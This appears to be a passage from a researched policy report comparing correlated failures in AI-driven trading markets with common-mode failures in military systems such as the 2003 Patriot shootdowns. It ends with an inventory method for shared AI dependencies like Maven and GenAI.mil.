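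Ross and colleagues then added misinformation by giving each model eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high. Each additional copy of a model now made the market worse. With no random traders left, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% under harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks.

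The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may come from the models following that instruction. Since every trader received the same comments and no market mixed model families, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared model from that of a shared source of information. Ross and colleagues argue that buying from more providers would not solve the problem. In a separate exercise with seven models, they found that the more capable models behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. That result rests on 21 pairs drawn from only those seven models, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

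*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates automated wealth managers that all check their risk and trade by the same steps. Their orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next risk check. Making their automatic rules less synchronised reduced market-wide selling, but giving the agents models from different providers did not. This fits the events of 2007, when funds with separate programs cut their positions for the same reason at the same time.

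Few studies compare markets made up of one model with markets that mix several. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds, using a classic experiment in which human traders tend to push an asset's price far above its known value until the price collapses. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market contained 20 copies of one of six models, and the copies did not know who their rivals were. The models varied less in strategy than people do, yet they did not reliably produce large bubbles. When every trader can calculate the asset's value, copies that all do so correctly have little reason to overpay.

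Other experiments are less favourable to language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models settled at the efficient price less well than human markets did, and that results differed greatly between model families. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the traders showed human-like biases and produced bubbles, though suitable instructions could dampen the bubbles.

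There is also evidence that agents built on language models are less uniform than people who fear monoculture assume. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents facing identical market conditions often made different trades, depending on how many reasoning steps they took, how the designers had arranged the agents and which sources they could use.

### A Federal Reserve test of AI herding

Herding can mean reacting alike to one signal, or setting aside one's own information to follow other people. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for the second kind in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the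 earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

The models followed their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They made the same trade whatever the hint in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd. Their written reasons suggest they relied on the hints because they usually valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, without considering what earlier trades revealed. After Hansen and Lee told them when following others would be profitable, the models herded far more, in about 47% of decisions in one version.

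This is good evidence that language models are less prone than professionals to copy other traders. It does not show whether they would fail together, because each trader in the experiment received its own hint. Traders who ignore the crowd will still trade the same way if they all receive the same hint, as they did in the market with false commentary. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effect of many firms using one model.

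One of their variations nevertheless produced a common-mode failure. The hints were colours, and in this version red meant good news and green meant bad, the reverse of the usual association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as it had before the change. A market made up only of Claude 3.5 copies would therefore have traded the wrong way in unison, unlike a mixture of the two models. Such a weakness may also matter more in a crisis, but according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, no experiment has tested whether AI herding increases under stress.

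### Crowded unwinds since 2007

Real funds have continued to lose money together. The losses below are estimates by Goldman Sachs and UBS, banks that serve hedge funds.

| Period | Funds | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| June to late July 2025 | Quantitative share funds | Lost 4.2% |
| First half of January 2026 | Systematic long-short funds | Lost about 1% in ten days |
| First two weeks of 2026 | Quantitative funds focused on American shares | Lost about 2.8% |
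| 22 June to early July 2026 | Systematic funds | Gain for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8% |

The 2025 episode has the most detailed analysis. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* reports that several investment styles, including momentum and profitability, moved together in an unusual way, plausibly because investors were closing crowded positions. Hedgeweek (2026) attributes the January losses to crowded positions in American shares. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026) reports that crowded trades unwound in March after the Iran war began. investingLive (2026) says funds had to cut risk quickly during the first quarter, which worsened their losses.

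The summer losses of 2026 came as popular AI-related shares fell. Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites a UBS note warning that borrowing in high-momentum shares had dropped but was still high enough to allow further selling. Mackenzie and Cooper, in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, report that funds run by human stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period because they too were in crowded technology trades.

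These losses look mild beside the falls of 5% to 30% in August 2007, but those figures came from individual funds that made the news. The recent figures are averages across many funds, which can hide a few very bad results. The banks can see their clients' positions, but outsiders get only published summaries. The reports contain no trade-by-trade test like Khandani and Lo's, and none attributes the losses to shared AI models.

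### When similarity does damage

Traders with similar strategies lost money together, or drove prices badly wrong, only when other conditions also held. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that correlated AI trading makes crash losses 1.18 to 1.54 times as large as fundamentals alone would, though these figures depend on how the model is calibrated. Some of the conditions below have more evidence than others.

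- Many traders act at the same moment on the same rule, holding or piece of information. A common supplier is not enough, since one model with different instructions can trade in opposite ways. This condition has the broadest support, from the Minority Game to the false-commentary markets.
- Each trade changes the price that the others face. In the model of overlapping portfolios, large collapses stopped once forced sales moved prices by less than a critical amount.
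- The shared response pushes the price away from its true value. Copies of one model improved prices when their information was sound and distorted them when it was false. This comes from a single study, but that study changed only the commentary between its good and bad markets.
- Losses force traders to sell. Borrowing was essential to the spread of failures between banks, and it explains much of August 2007. It is not needed for wild prices, which also appeared in simulations without any borrowing.
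- Too few traders are willing and able to take the other side in time. Johnson and colleagues calculate that adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones should shrink the largest swings about tenfold. The evidence from real markets is indirect, since the retreat of market makers in 2007 is itself an inference from prices.

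## Which parts of the market mechanism exist in armed forces

Armed forces easily meet one condition for crowded losses, since thousands of units may rely on the same weapon, signal or model. The other conditions are harder to find. Military units have no lenders who can demand repayment, and no common price moves against every unit when one acts. In the public record, when several units have failed together, the cause has usually been a flaw in every copy of a system or the loss of something they all used. Few cases resemble the chain of sales in August 2007.

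### Three routes to failing together

Systems can fail together in three ways. In a copied error, every copy has the same flaw and makes the same mistake on the same input, even if the copies never communicate. In a chain reaction, one unit's action changes what the others detect or must do, and they react in turn. In a lost service, each unit works as designed, but something external that they all depend on, such as a satellite signal, stops.

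The losses of August 2007 were a chain reaction. The funds ran separate programs, but the losses spread because each sale moved the prices that the other funds faced. In the Federal Reserve experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed the red and green hints. This was a copied error, which any number of copies of the model would have repeated without affecting one another.

The route determines how testers can find the problem. They can find a copied error by testing a single copy on the right input. To find a chain reaction, they have to run several units together, and to see the effect of losing a service, they have to switch it off.

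### Counterparts to positions, leverage and prices

Relying on the same equipment, data or procedure for the same job is the military counterpart of funds holding the same shares. One example is Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted up to 40 American Patriot batteries and 22 more from four coalition countries for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A commander can see this kind of overlap more easily than a fund manager could, because an army knows how many Patriots it owns, whereas the funds could not see one another's holdings. The army may still not know which parts two differently named products have in common.

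Leverage magnified the funds' losses and let lenders force sales at the worst moment. Armed forces have no lenders, but a crew that believes a missile is coming faces a deadline, because it must fire before the missile arrives. In one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crew had about a minute to decide, and British investigators concluded that a delay would probably have corrected the mistake. A fund that had to sell on Thursday 9 August 2007, a day before prices recovered, was in a similar position. The resemblance is only partial, because one fund's losses could trigger margin calls and sales at another, while one battery's mistake does not shorten another battery's deadline.

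Losses can still cause further losses when units defend one another and have little spare capacity. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten batteries defend one another, each can stop 12 missiles per attack, and the enemy fires 100 at a time. If one battery drops out, the other nine can still stop every missile. If two drop out, the other eight can stop only 96, so four get through. If one in four missiles that get through destroys a battery, seven batteries face the next attack. They let 16 missiles through and lose four more batteries, and the last three then let 64 through. This chain reaction needs neither a price nor a lender. Spare capacity protects the batteries much as low leverage would have protected the funds.

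Armed forces have no equivalent of the share price, which reached every fund at once without any message from the seller and moved further the more a fund sold. Military units affect one another through channels such as reports over a data link, radar emissions that interfere with each other, a common stock of interceptors, or orders from a headquarters. Each channel reaches only the units connected to it. Reports can also include corrections, which the falling price did not provide to funds that were being forced to sell.

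Armed forces also have no counterpart to the rebound. Prices recovered once the selling stopped, and a fund that had held on got most of its money back. A force can regain a lost signal, but not a lost aircraft and its crew.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's mission in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board judged it a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

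How bad that record looks depends on the comparison. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how the system's designers had treated its human operators, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch needs that figure. A pilot weighing the danger of one flight needs the loss rate per flight, which was about one in 20,000 over the campaign's 41,000 coalition flights. The Board noted that with about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, friendly aircraft may have come under Patriot observation millions of times, so even a very rare fault would eventually kill someone.

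The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because programmers had based it on the many such missiles available worldwide.

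The radar then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted set of codes because nobody had loaded them. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

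In the second shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Official and expert accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account, a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. In that account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. As in the example of the ten matching radar reports, the agreement was falsely reassuring. Everyone became "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches.

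*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different sequence. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own radar, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

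In Central Command's account, the units' reports to one another reinforced a copied error. Hawley's account could describe a chain reaction. Scharre, who also accepts the false track, says the interference may have come from an unusual arrangement of the radars, in which case one unit's radar may have changed what another detected. Hawley worked on the Army's own assessment and explains how the missile reached the jet, whereas Central Command's summary does not explain how operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. But Hawley's 2007 report described the F/A-18 simply as misclassified. The public documents do not settle which account is right.

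A third incident was clearly a chain reaction. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot, believing he faced an enemy missile battery, fired and destroyed the radar. The U.S. Army (2004) reported no deaths or injuries. The battery's action changed what the pilot's instruments detected, and his reasonable reaction damaged his own side. The chain reaction stopped after one step because the battery did not fire back.

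The widest failure involved no technical fault. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers authorised a specific engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, including the batteries that had made no mistake. The funds that cut their borrowing in August 2007 also took a prudent step that led to large combined losses, but many managers made that choice separately, whereas one authority made this one for every battery. Patriots launched nothing more during the campaign, and Hawley attributes the absence of consequences to luck, because no more ballistic missiles came.

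### Was it one battery?

The inquiries do not support Branko Ruzic's view, in his Small Wars Journal article on shared AI models, that the 2003 fault lay in a single battery.

The British board named eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Three seem to have applied to American Patriot crews in general: the computer's broad description of missiles, the rules of engagement, and training to fire early and trust the system. Only two were specific to the battery, which lacked the second set of IFF codes and had poor links to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Another factor was the Tornado's faulty equipment. The last two, flight routes and the instructions given to aircrew, were matters for the planners of the air campaign.

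Other evidence suggests the problem was not confined to one battery. At least two batteries were involved in the F/A-18 incident, whichever account of it is correct. Hawley (2007) reported that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that this knowledge never reached crew training. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Pilots also knew of the danger, and according to UPI (2003), White's last e-mail home named American Patriots as one of his main concerns.

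Central Command placed more weight on the aircraft, blaming the Tornado's IFF failure for the misidentification and finding no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, because a working IFF reply would have prevented the launch, but it leaves out the software that mistook a descending aircraft for a missile.

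Ruzic's warning still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. Many batteries had the flaw in 2003, yet they shot down only two aircraft. The flaw led to the Tornado being shot down only when the flight path, the failed IFF unit, the missing codes and the poor communications coincided. Every unit with a copied error can fail, but whether many fail at once depends on how common the trigger is and how quickly someone intervenes.

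### Eight fighters and the date line

One trigger reached every copy of the software at once in February 2007, when eight American F-22 fighters were making their first deployment to the Pacific. Scharre writes that all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. The software could not handle the change of date, and testers had not tried it. The pilots lost navigation, among other functions, and got back to Hawaii by following their refuelling tankers, which did not have the fault.

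The failure affected all eight aircraft, as expected when every copy of an error meets the same input. Flying a single aircraft across the line would have revealed the error, while thousands of flying hours on one side would not have. The evidence is thinner than for the Patriots because Scharre's source is a retired Air Force general, Don Sheppard, speaking on CNN that month, and not a published inquiry.

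Scharre uses the case to argue that large programs always contain such surprises. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the best rates, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors in every aircraft with the same software. Nearly all of them would probably be harmless.

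A copied error does more harm the longer it runs before a person can stop it. To illustrate this, Scharre supposes that four weapons that attack radars all have the same faulty targeting software, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones.

- The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. A crew that sees one go astray can stop firing.
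- The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can hit only one wrong target, but its crew may be unable to recall those already in the air.
- A hypothetical reusable drone that asks for approval before each shot would do about as little damage as a HARM.
- A hypothetical reusable drone that needs no approval could go on attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles, and so could every other drone of its type.

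Scharre derives his concern about flaws repeated across a fleet from the last of these. The record partly supports it. The F-22s show that a whole formation can fail at once, and the Patriots show that a flaw shared by many batteries can lead an automated weapon to kill friendly crews. No public case combines the two. Scharre credits the Patriot operators with stopping the system before isolated errors became mass fratricide.

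### Jammed shells and a silent network

Ukraine has provided the clearest cases of lost services. Its artillery received American Excalibur shells, which steer by GPS, and Russian forces learned to jam the signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later. Both figures come from his testimony, not from a published inquiry.

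After that drop, firing more shells gives a gunner much less assurance of a hit. If ten shells each have an independent 70% chance of hitting, all ten will miss about six times in a million. At 6%, all ten will miss 54% of the time. The shells became less accurate because they all needed the same signal and an opponent jammed it, not because they developed faults or affected one another. Jamming works only within range of the jammer, however, so shells may still work elsewhere. The decline over six weeks also shows an enemy adapting to a weapon. This has no counterpart in the events of August 2007, when the funds could lose money without anyone attacking them.

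Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, stopped working around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, without any enemy action. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice-president of engineering, attributed the outage to a failure of internal software services that run the core network. Ukrainian units use Starlink for communications and to send video from drones, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. Units with different drones and different commanders lost their connection at the same time.

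Two and a half hours is about 0.03% of a year. A purchaser who saw only the annual figure would think the service excellent, and by the usual standards of communications it was. But the figure does not show that every unit lost service at the same time, so none could get help from a neighbour with the same equipment.

### Friendly fire from the Red Sea to the Iran war

The most recent shootdowns are harder to classify, partly because some investigations are unfinished. The best documented occurred in December 2024. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s within about a minute while their carrier, the Harry S. Truman, was conducting flight operations. One missile hit and the other missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

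Investigators concluded that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in his command centre could not help him regain it. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* adds that the ship had too few chances to train with the rest of its group. These were repeated errors by one crew, so the case is weak evidence of whether separate ships would fail together. But U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) covers four incidents in a single deployment. These could have common human causes, such as training or fatigue, that are unrelated to software.

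The Iran war has added two cases. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March, US time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The announcement gave no cause. If one Kuwaiti unit fired on all three, this was a repeated error like the one on the Gettysburg. If several units fired separately, they failed together, and investigators would need to check whether they shared a track, a display or an IFF problem.

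On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman. Central Command's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft had targeted it, and the full investigation continues (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The Pentagon now wants to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), which matters to anyone searching official records for later cases.

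The table sorts the cases by the route that the public evidence best supports.

| Case | What failed | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | One battery, with a flaw that others shared | Copied error |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | At least two batteries and a command centre | Copied error or chain reaction; accounts differ |
| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | A battery and a pilot | Chain reaction |
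| Patriot's authority to fire, April 2003 | Every Patriot unit in the campaign | Lost service, by order |
| F-22s at the date line, 2007 | Eight of eight aircraft | Copied error |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Shells within range of jammers | Lost service |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Users along the whole front | Lost service |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | One crew, repeatedly | No joint failure |
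| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Unclear how many units | Not established |
| F-16 near Oman, December 2026 | One aircraft | Not established |

Five of the ten failures are copied errors or lost services, and only one is clearly a chain reaction. The sample is small and includes only failures that became public, so the proportions mean little. Chain reactions may also be missed more often, because accident investigators usually start from one wreck and work backwards, while finding a chain reaction requires comparing the logs of several units. Khandani and Lo could reconstruct August 2007 from outside because every trade left a public price, but armed forces publish nothing similar.

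### The case against the market analogy

The best objection to comparing an armed force with a market is that a force has no common price, so an error in one battery need not spread to another. Most of the errors in the table did not. An analyst therefore has no grounds for applying the fivefold growth in losses from the worked example of August 2007, or the crash multiples from market models, to a group of air-defence batteries.

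Chain reactions can happen without a price, as the one between the F-16 and the Patriot radar did. Links between units may also be multiplying. In 2005 the Defense Science Board thought the American services were a long way from sharing target information routinely, and described a Patriot battery as potentially "very much alone". Ruzic reports that Britain is now expanding Project Nexus, a £19.7 million cloud system that combines sensor data from NATO partners into one picture of the airspace. Better links might have saved the Tornado, since the British board thought a crew with a wider view would have been more likely to recognise it, but they would also spread a false track further.

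A second objection is that people make the decisions in a force and can refuse to follow a machine. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had actually picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre argues that people protect a force in this way because they differ from one another.

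People also ran the funds in August 2007, and their individually sensible decisions to cut risk deepened the losses. Military training also makes people more alike. Patriot crews learned to trust the system, and Army investigators quoted in Hawley's 2007 report criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgment. Hawley concludes from 35 years' experience that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the warning system, because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. A person is a useful check if he has such a reason and time to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either in its one minute.

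Allies fly different aircraft and buy from different companies, whereas the quantitative funds held much the same few hundred shares. This variety probably limits copied errors, but it protects less against the loss of a shared service, because very different machines may need the same signal. The British Tornado and the American F/A-18 had different manufacturers and different software, but both depended on IFF to identify them as friendly to a Patriot battery. Likewise, drones that relied on Starlink would have lost their connection in the July 2025 outage even if they had come from ten different companies.

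The claim that war moves too slowly for a market-style collapse is the weakest of the four. Air defence is fast. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, and the Gettysburg fired twice within a minute. The market collapse of August 2007 was not especially fast, since the worst of it took four days. A slower pace gives commanders time to correct a fault, but the correction may cause the next one. In the ten days between the two Patriot shootdowns, commanders introduced the standby order, which, if Hawley's account is right, turned an instruction to get ready into an instruction to fire.

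The problem is worse in war than in markets because, as Scharre points out, nobody can pause both sides of a war the way exchanges can halt trading. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, after an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. Investigators still disagree about how much other causes contributed. Regulators responded with automatic halts, and exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015. In April 2003 the Air Force could halt the Army's Patriots, but it could not have halted an Iraqi missile launched the next day.

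## Listing what forces and allies share

A software error or the loss of a service can affect every unit that relies on the same software or signal, so a force has to know which units those are to judge its exposure. An equipment list isn't enough, because one product may contain different models in two countries, and products with different names may contain the same model. The inventory has to record, layer by layer, the software, models and services that each product depends on.

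### Seven layers

| Layer | What to record for each system |
|---|---|
| Sensors and positioning signals | The radars, satellites, identification signals and navigation signals it needs |
| Training data | The data its models learned from, how old the data are, and who labelled them |
| Base model | The exact model and version, and any later adaptation |
| Software platform | The program that combines data and models and shows the result to the user |
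| Network and cloud | The links and data centres it runs on |
| Supplier | Every company that can update, change or withdraw a part |
| Rules for acting on outputs | The score that triggers action, who approves it, how long they have, and what they do if the system stops |

Training data is usually the hardest layer to fill in, because companies seldom publish what data they train their models on. Two suppliers may train separate models on the same archive of ship photographs. If the archive lacks one class of ship, both models will probably misidentify ships of that class, even though the contracts list two companies and two models.

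The rules are easy to leave out of the list because they are not software, but they determine whether a wrong output leads to a wrong act. If two allies use unrelated models but both let crews fire on a low score after a few seconds, a false track that both models misclassify will draw fire from both allies.

### Filling in the list

1. Choose one job for which the force counts on a second system, such as identifying aircraft near a base. A list of everything a force owns would never be finished.
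2. Write down every system that does this job, including allies' systems and the older equipment that units keep as a backup.
3. Fill in the seven layers for each system, with version numbers and dates.
4. Compare the systems in pairs and mark each layer "same", "different" or "unknown". Treat "unknown" as "same" until the supplier shows otherwise, since a commander who wrongly assumes independence finds out when the backup fails.
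5. For each match, note what would trigger a joint failure: an unfamiliar input, a faulty update, jamming, a cancelled contract.
6. Repeat the comparison whenever a layer changes.

The invented example below covers three allies that all use AI to identify ships from satellite images.

| Layer | Ally A | Ally B | Ally C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning signal | GPS | GPS | GPS |
| Training data | Archive 1 | Archive 2 | Archive 1 |
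| Base model | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| Platform | Platform P | Platform P | National system |

A faulty update to Platform P would stop A and B. A and C would both misidentify a ship missing from Archive 1, and GPS jamming would affect all three. The alliance has three models, two platforms, two archives and one positioning signal, so the number of independent systems depends on what goes wrong.

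### Maven in American hands

The largest shared entry in late 2026 is the Maven Smart System, the American targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to have technology companies build AI tools for finding targets. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) explains that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to American forces and their allies, although American taxpayers paid for its development. Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, so the platform and the model need separate entries.

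Use of Maven has grown quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The older systems may have drawn on the same data, so the loss of variety may be smaller than their number would imply. But a fault in Maven can now disrupt work that used to depend on separate programs.

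The Iran campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best-documented use. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They report a tempo more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

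That pace matters for the layer of rules. The law lecturer Jessica Dorsey calculates that American and Israeli forces hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, which leaves an average of 70 seconds to verify each one. Her figure comes from Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. The average understates the time available if many teams worked in parallel, as they presumably did, or if staff had checked some targets before the war. Even so, an inventory that records only "a person approves" omits how much time that person had.

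### NATO, Poland and the allies that held back

NATO has its own version, MSS NATO. The alliance completed the purchase in only six months, according to hi-tech.ua's *Palantir artificial intelligence system adopted for NATO use*, which relies on the Financial Times. The system was fully operational by July 2026, with access to the alliance's classified network, according to Kort.news.

Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven on 27 November 2026. *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) puts its value at about $300 million, and *Poland signs AI deal with 'controversial' US tech firm Palantir* (Jones, 2026) traces the talks back to 2023. The Polish version will be called Saturn, and every command and branch of the Polish forces is due to benefit. The defence ministry promises that Saturn will run on the military's own closed infrastructure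 and that Palantir will have no remote access, data or encryption keys. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes the ministry's statement. The article was published by Antiwar.com, which campaigns against such systems.

Poland therefore shares the platform layer with NATO and the United States but keeps its own network. The ministry's assurances cover data and access, but not which language models Saturn will run. If it runs the same models as American headquarters, Polish and American staffs could receive the same wrong assessment even though their computers are not connected. The overlap is partly deliberate, because compatibility with NATO systems was a key criterion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026).

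To reassure Europeans about losing the service, Palantir maintains that neither it nor the American government can switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). Palantir executive Louis Mosley compares Maven to Microsoft Word, whose maker cannot read what customers write. Even if these assurances are entirely true, they remove only one route to joint failure, because forces using the same software would still share its bugs.

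Other European forces have been wary of Palantir. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) describes defence ministries looking for ways to rely less on Palantir and on American technology generally. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Force | Platform | Hosting and models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven | Several companies' models; officials report that Claude has been removed from Maven |
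| NATO commands | MSS NATO | Access to the alliance's classified network |
| Poland | Maven, as Saturn | Polish military infrastructure; models not announced |
| Germany | None yet; the Bundeswehr does without Maven | To be decided |
| Netherlands | Evaluating Maven; small-scale use of Palantir software since 2010 | To be decided |
| France | The intelligence service recently dropped Palantir | – |

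Germany plans to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027 and is comparing offers from 30 companies, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). This would give the alliance a second platform, but its members might still share other layers. German officers in a NATO headquarters would still work from Maven's output, and the winning product might contain an American base model. If most European forces then bought the same alternative, they would depend less on the United States but would share a new platform.

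### GenAI.mil and open-weight models

Most American military personnel are more likely to use a language model on GenAI.mil, a website for office work, than in Maven. The Pentagon launched the site in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and at first it offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the other two models were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

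Vincent lists Starshield AI as the provider of Grok. Starshield is also the name of the military satellite service run by SpaceX, the company behind Starlink. If Starshield AI and the satellite service have the same owner, as the name suggests, a unit could depend on that owner for both its data link and its planning drafts.

Habits can create shared dependence without any purchase. According to an official in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. If many offices adopt that rule, drafts that seem to come from separate teams will all have passed through one of three models. Another official complained that GenAI.mil could not be connected to other programs or to an inbox, so for now people still have to move at least some of the text by hand.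 This slows the work but also keeps errors from spreading automatically.

Open-weight models are harder to list because anyone can download them and run them privately, and there may be no contract to find. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The researchers did not say whether any unit used it. The project is two years old and is weak evidence of what Chinese forces run now, but it shows that two opponents can share a base model. An army that uses an open-weight model should assume that its enemy has the same copy and can test decoys on it in private. However, no supplier can withdraw a model that the army already holds.

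### How the Pentagon changed suppliers in 2026

Anthropic's models were the first the Pentagon deployed on classified networks, and for a time the only ones. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. The war with Iran began that month while Claude was still in use inside Maven, so the order could not take effect at once.

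According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of companies cleared to run such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. They link to a Breaking Defense report of seven newly cleared firms, so the eight may include Anthropic. Both figures are for permitted suppliers, and a given headquarters may use models from far fewer.

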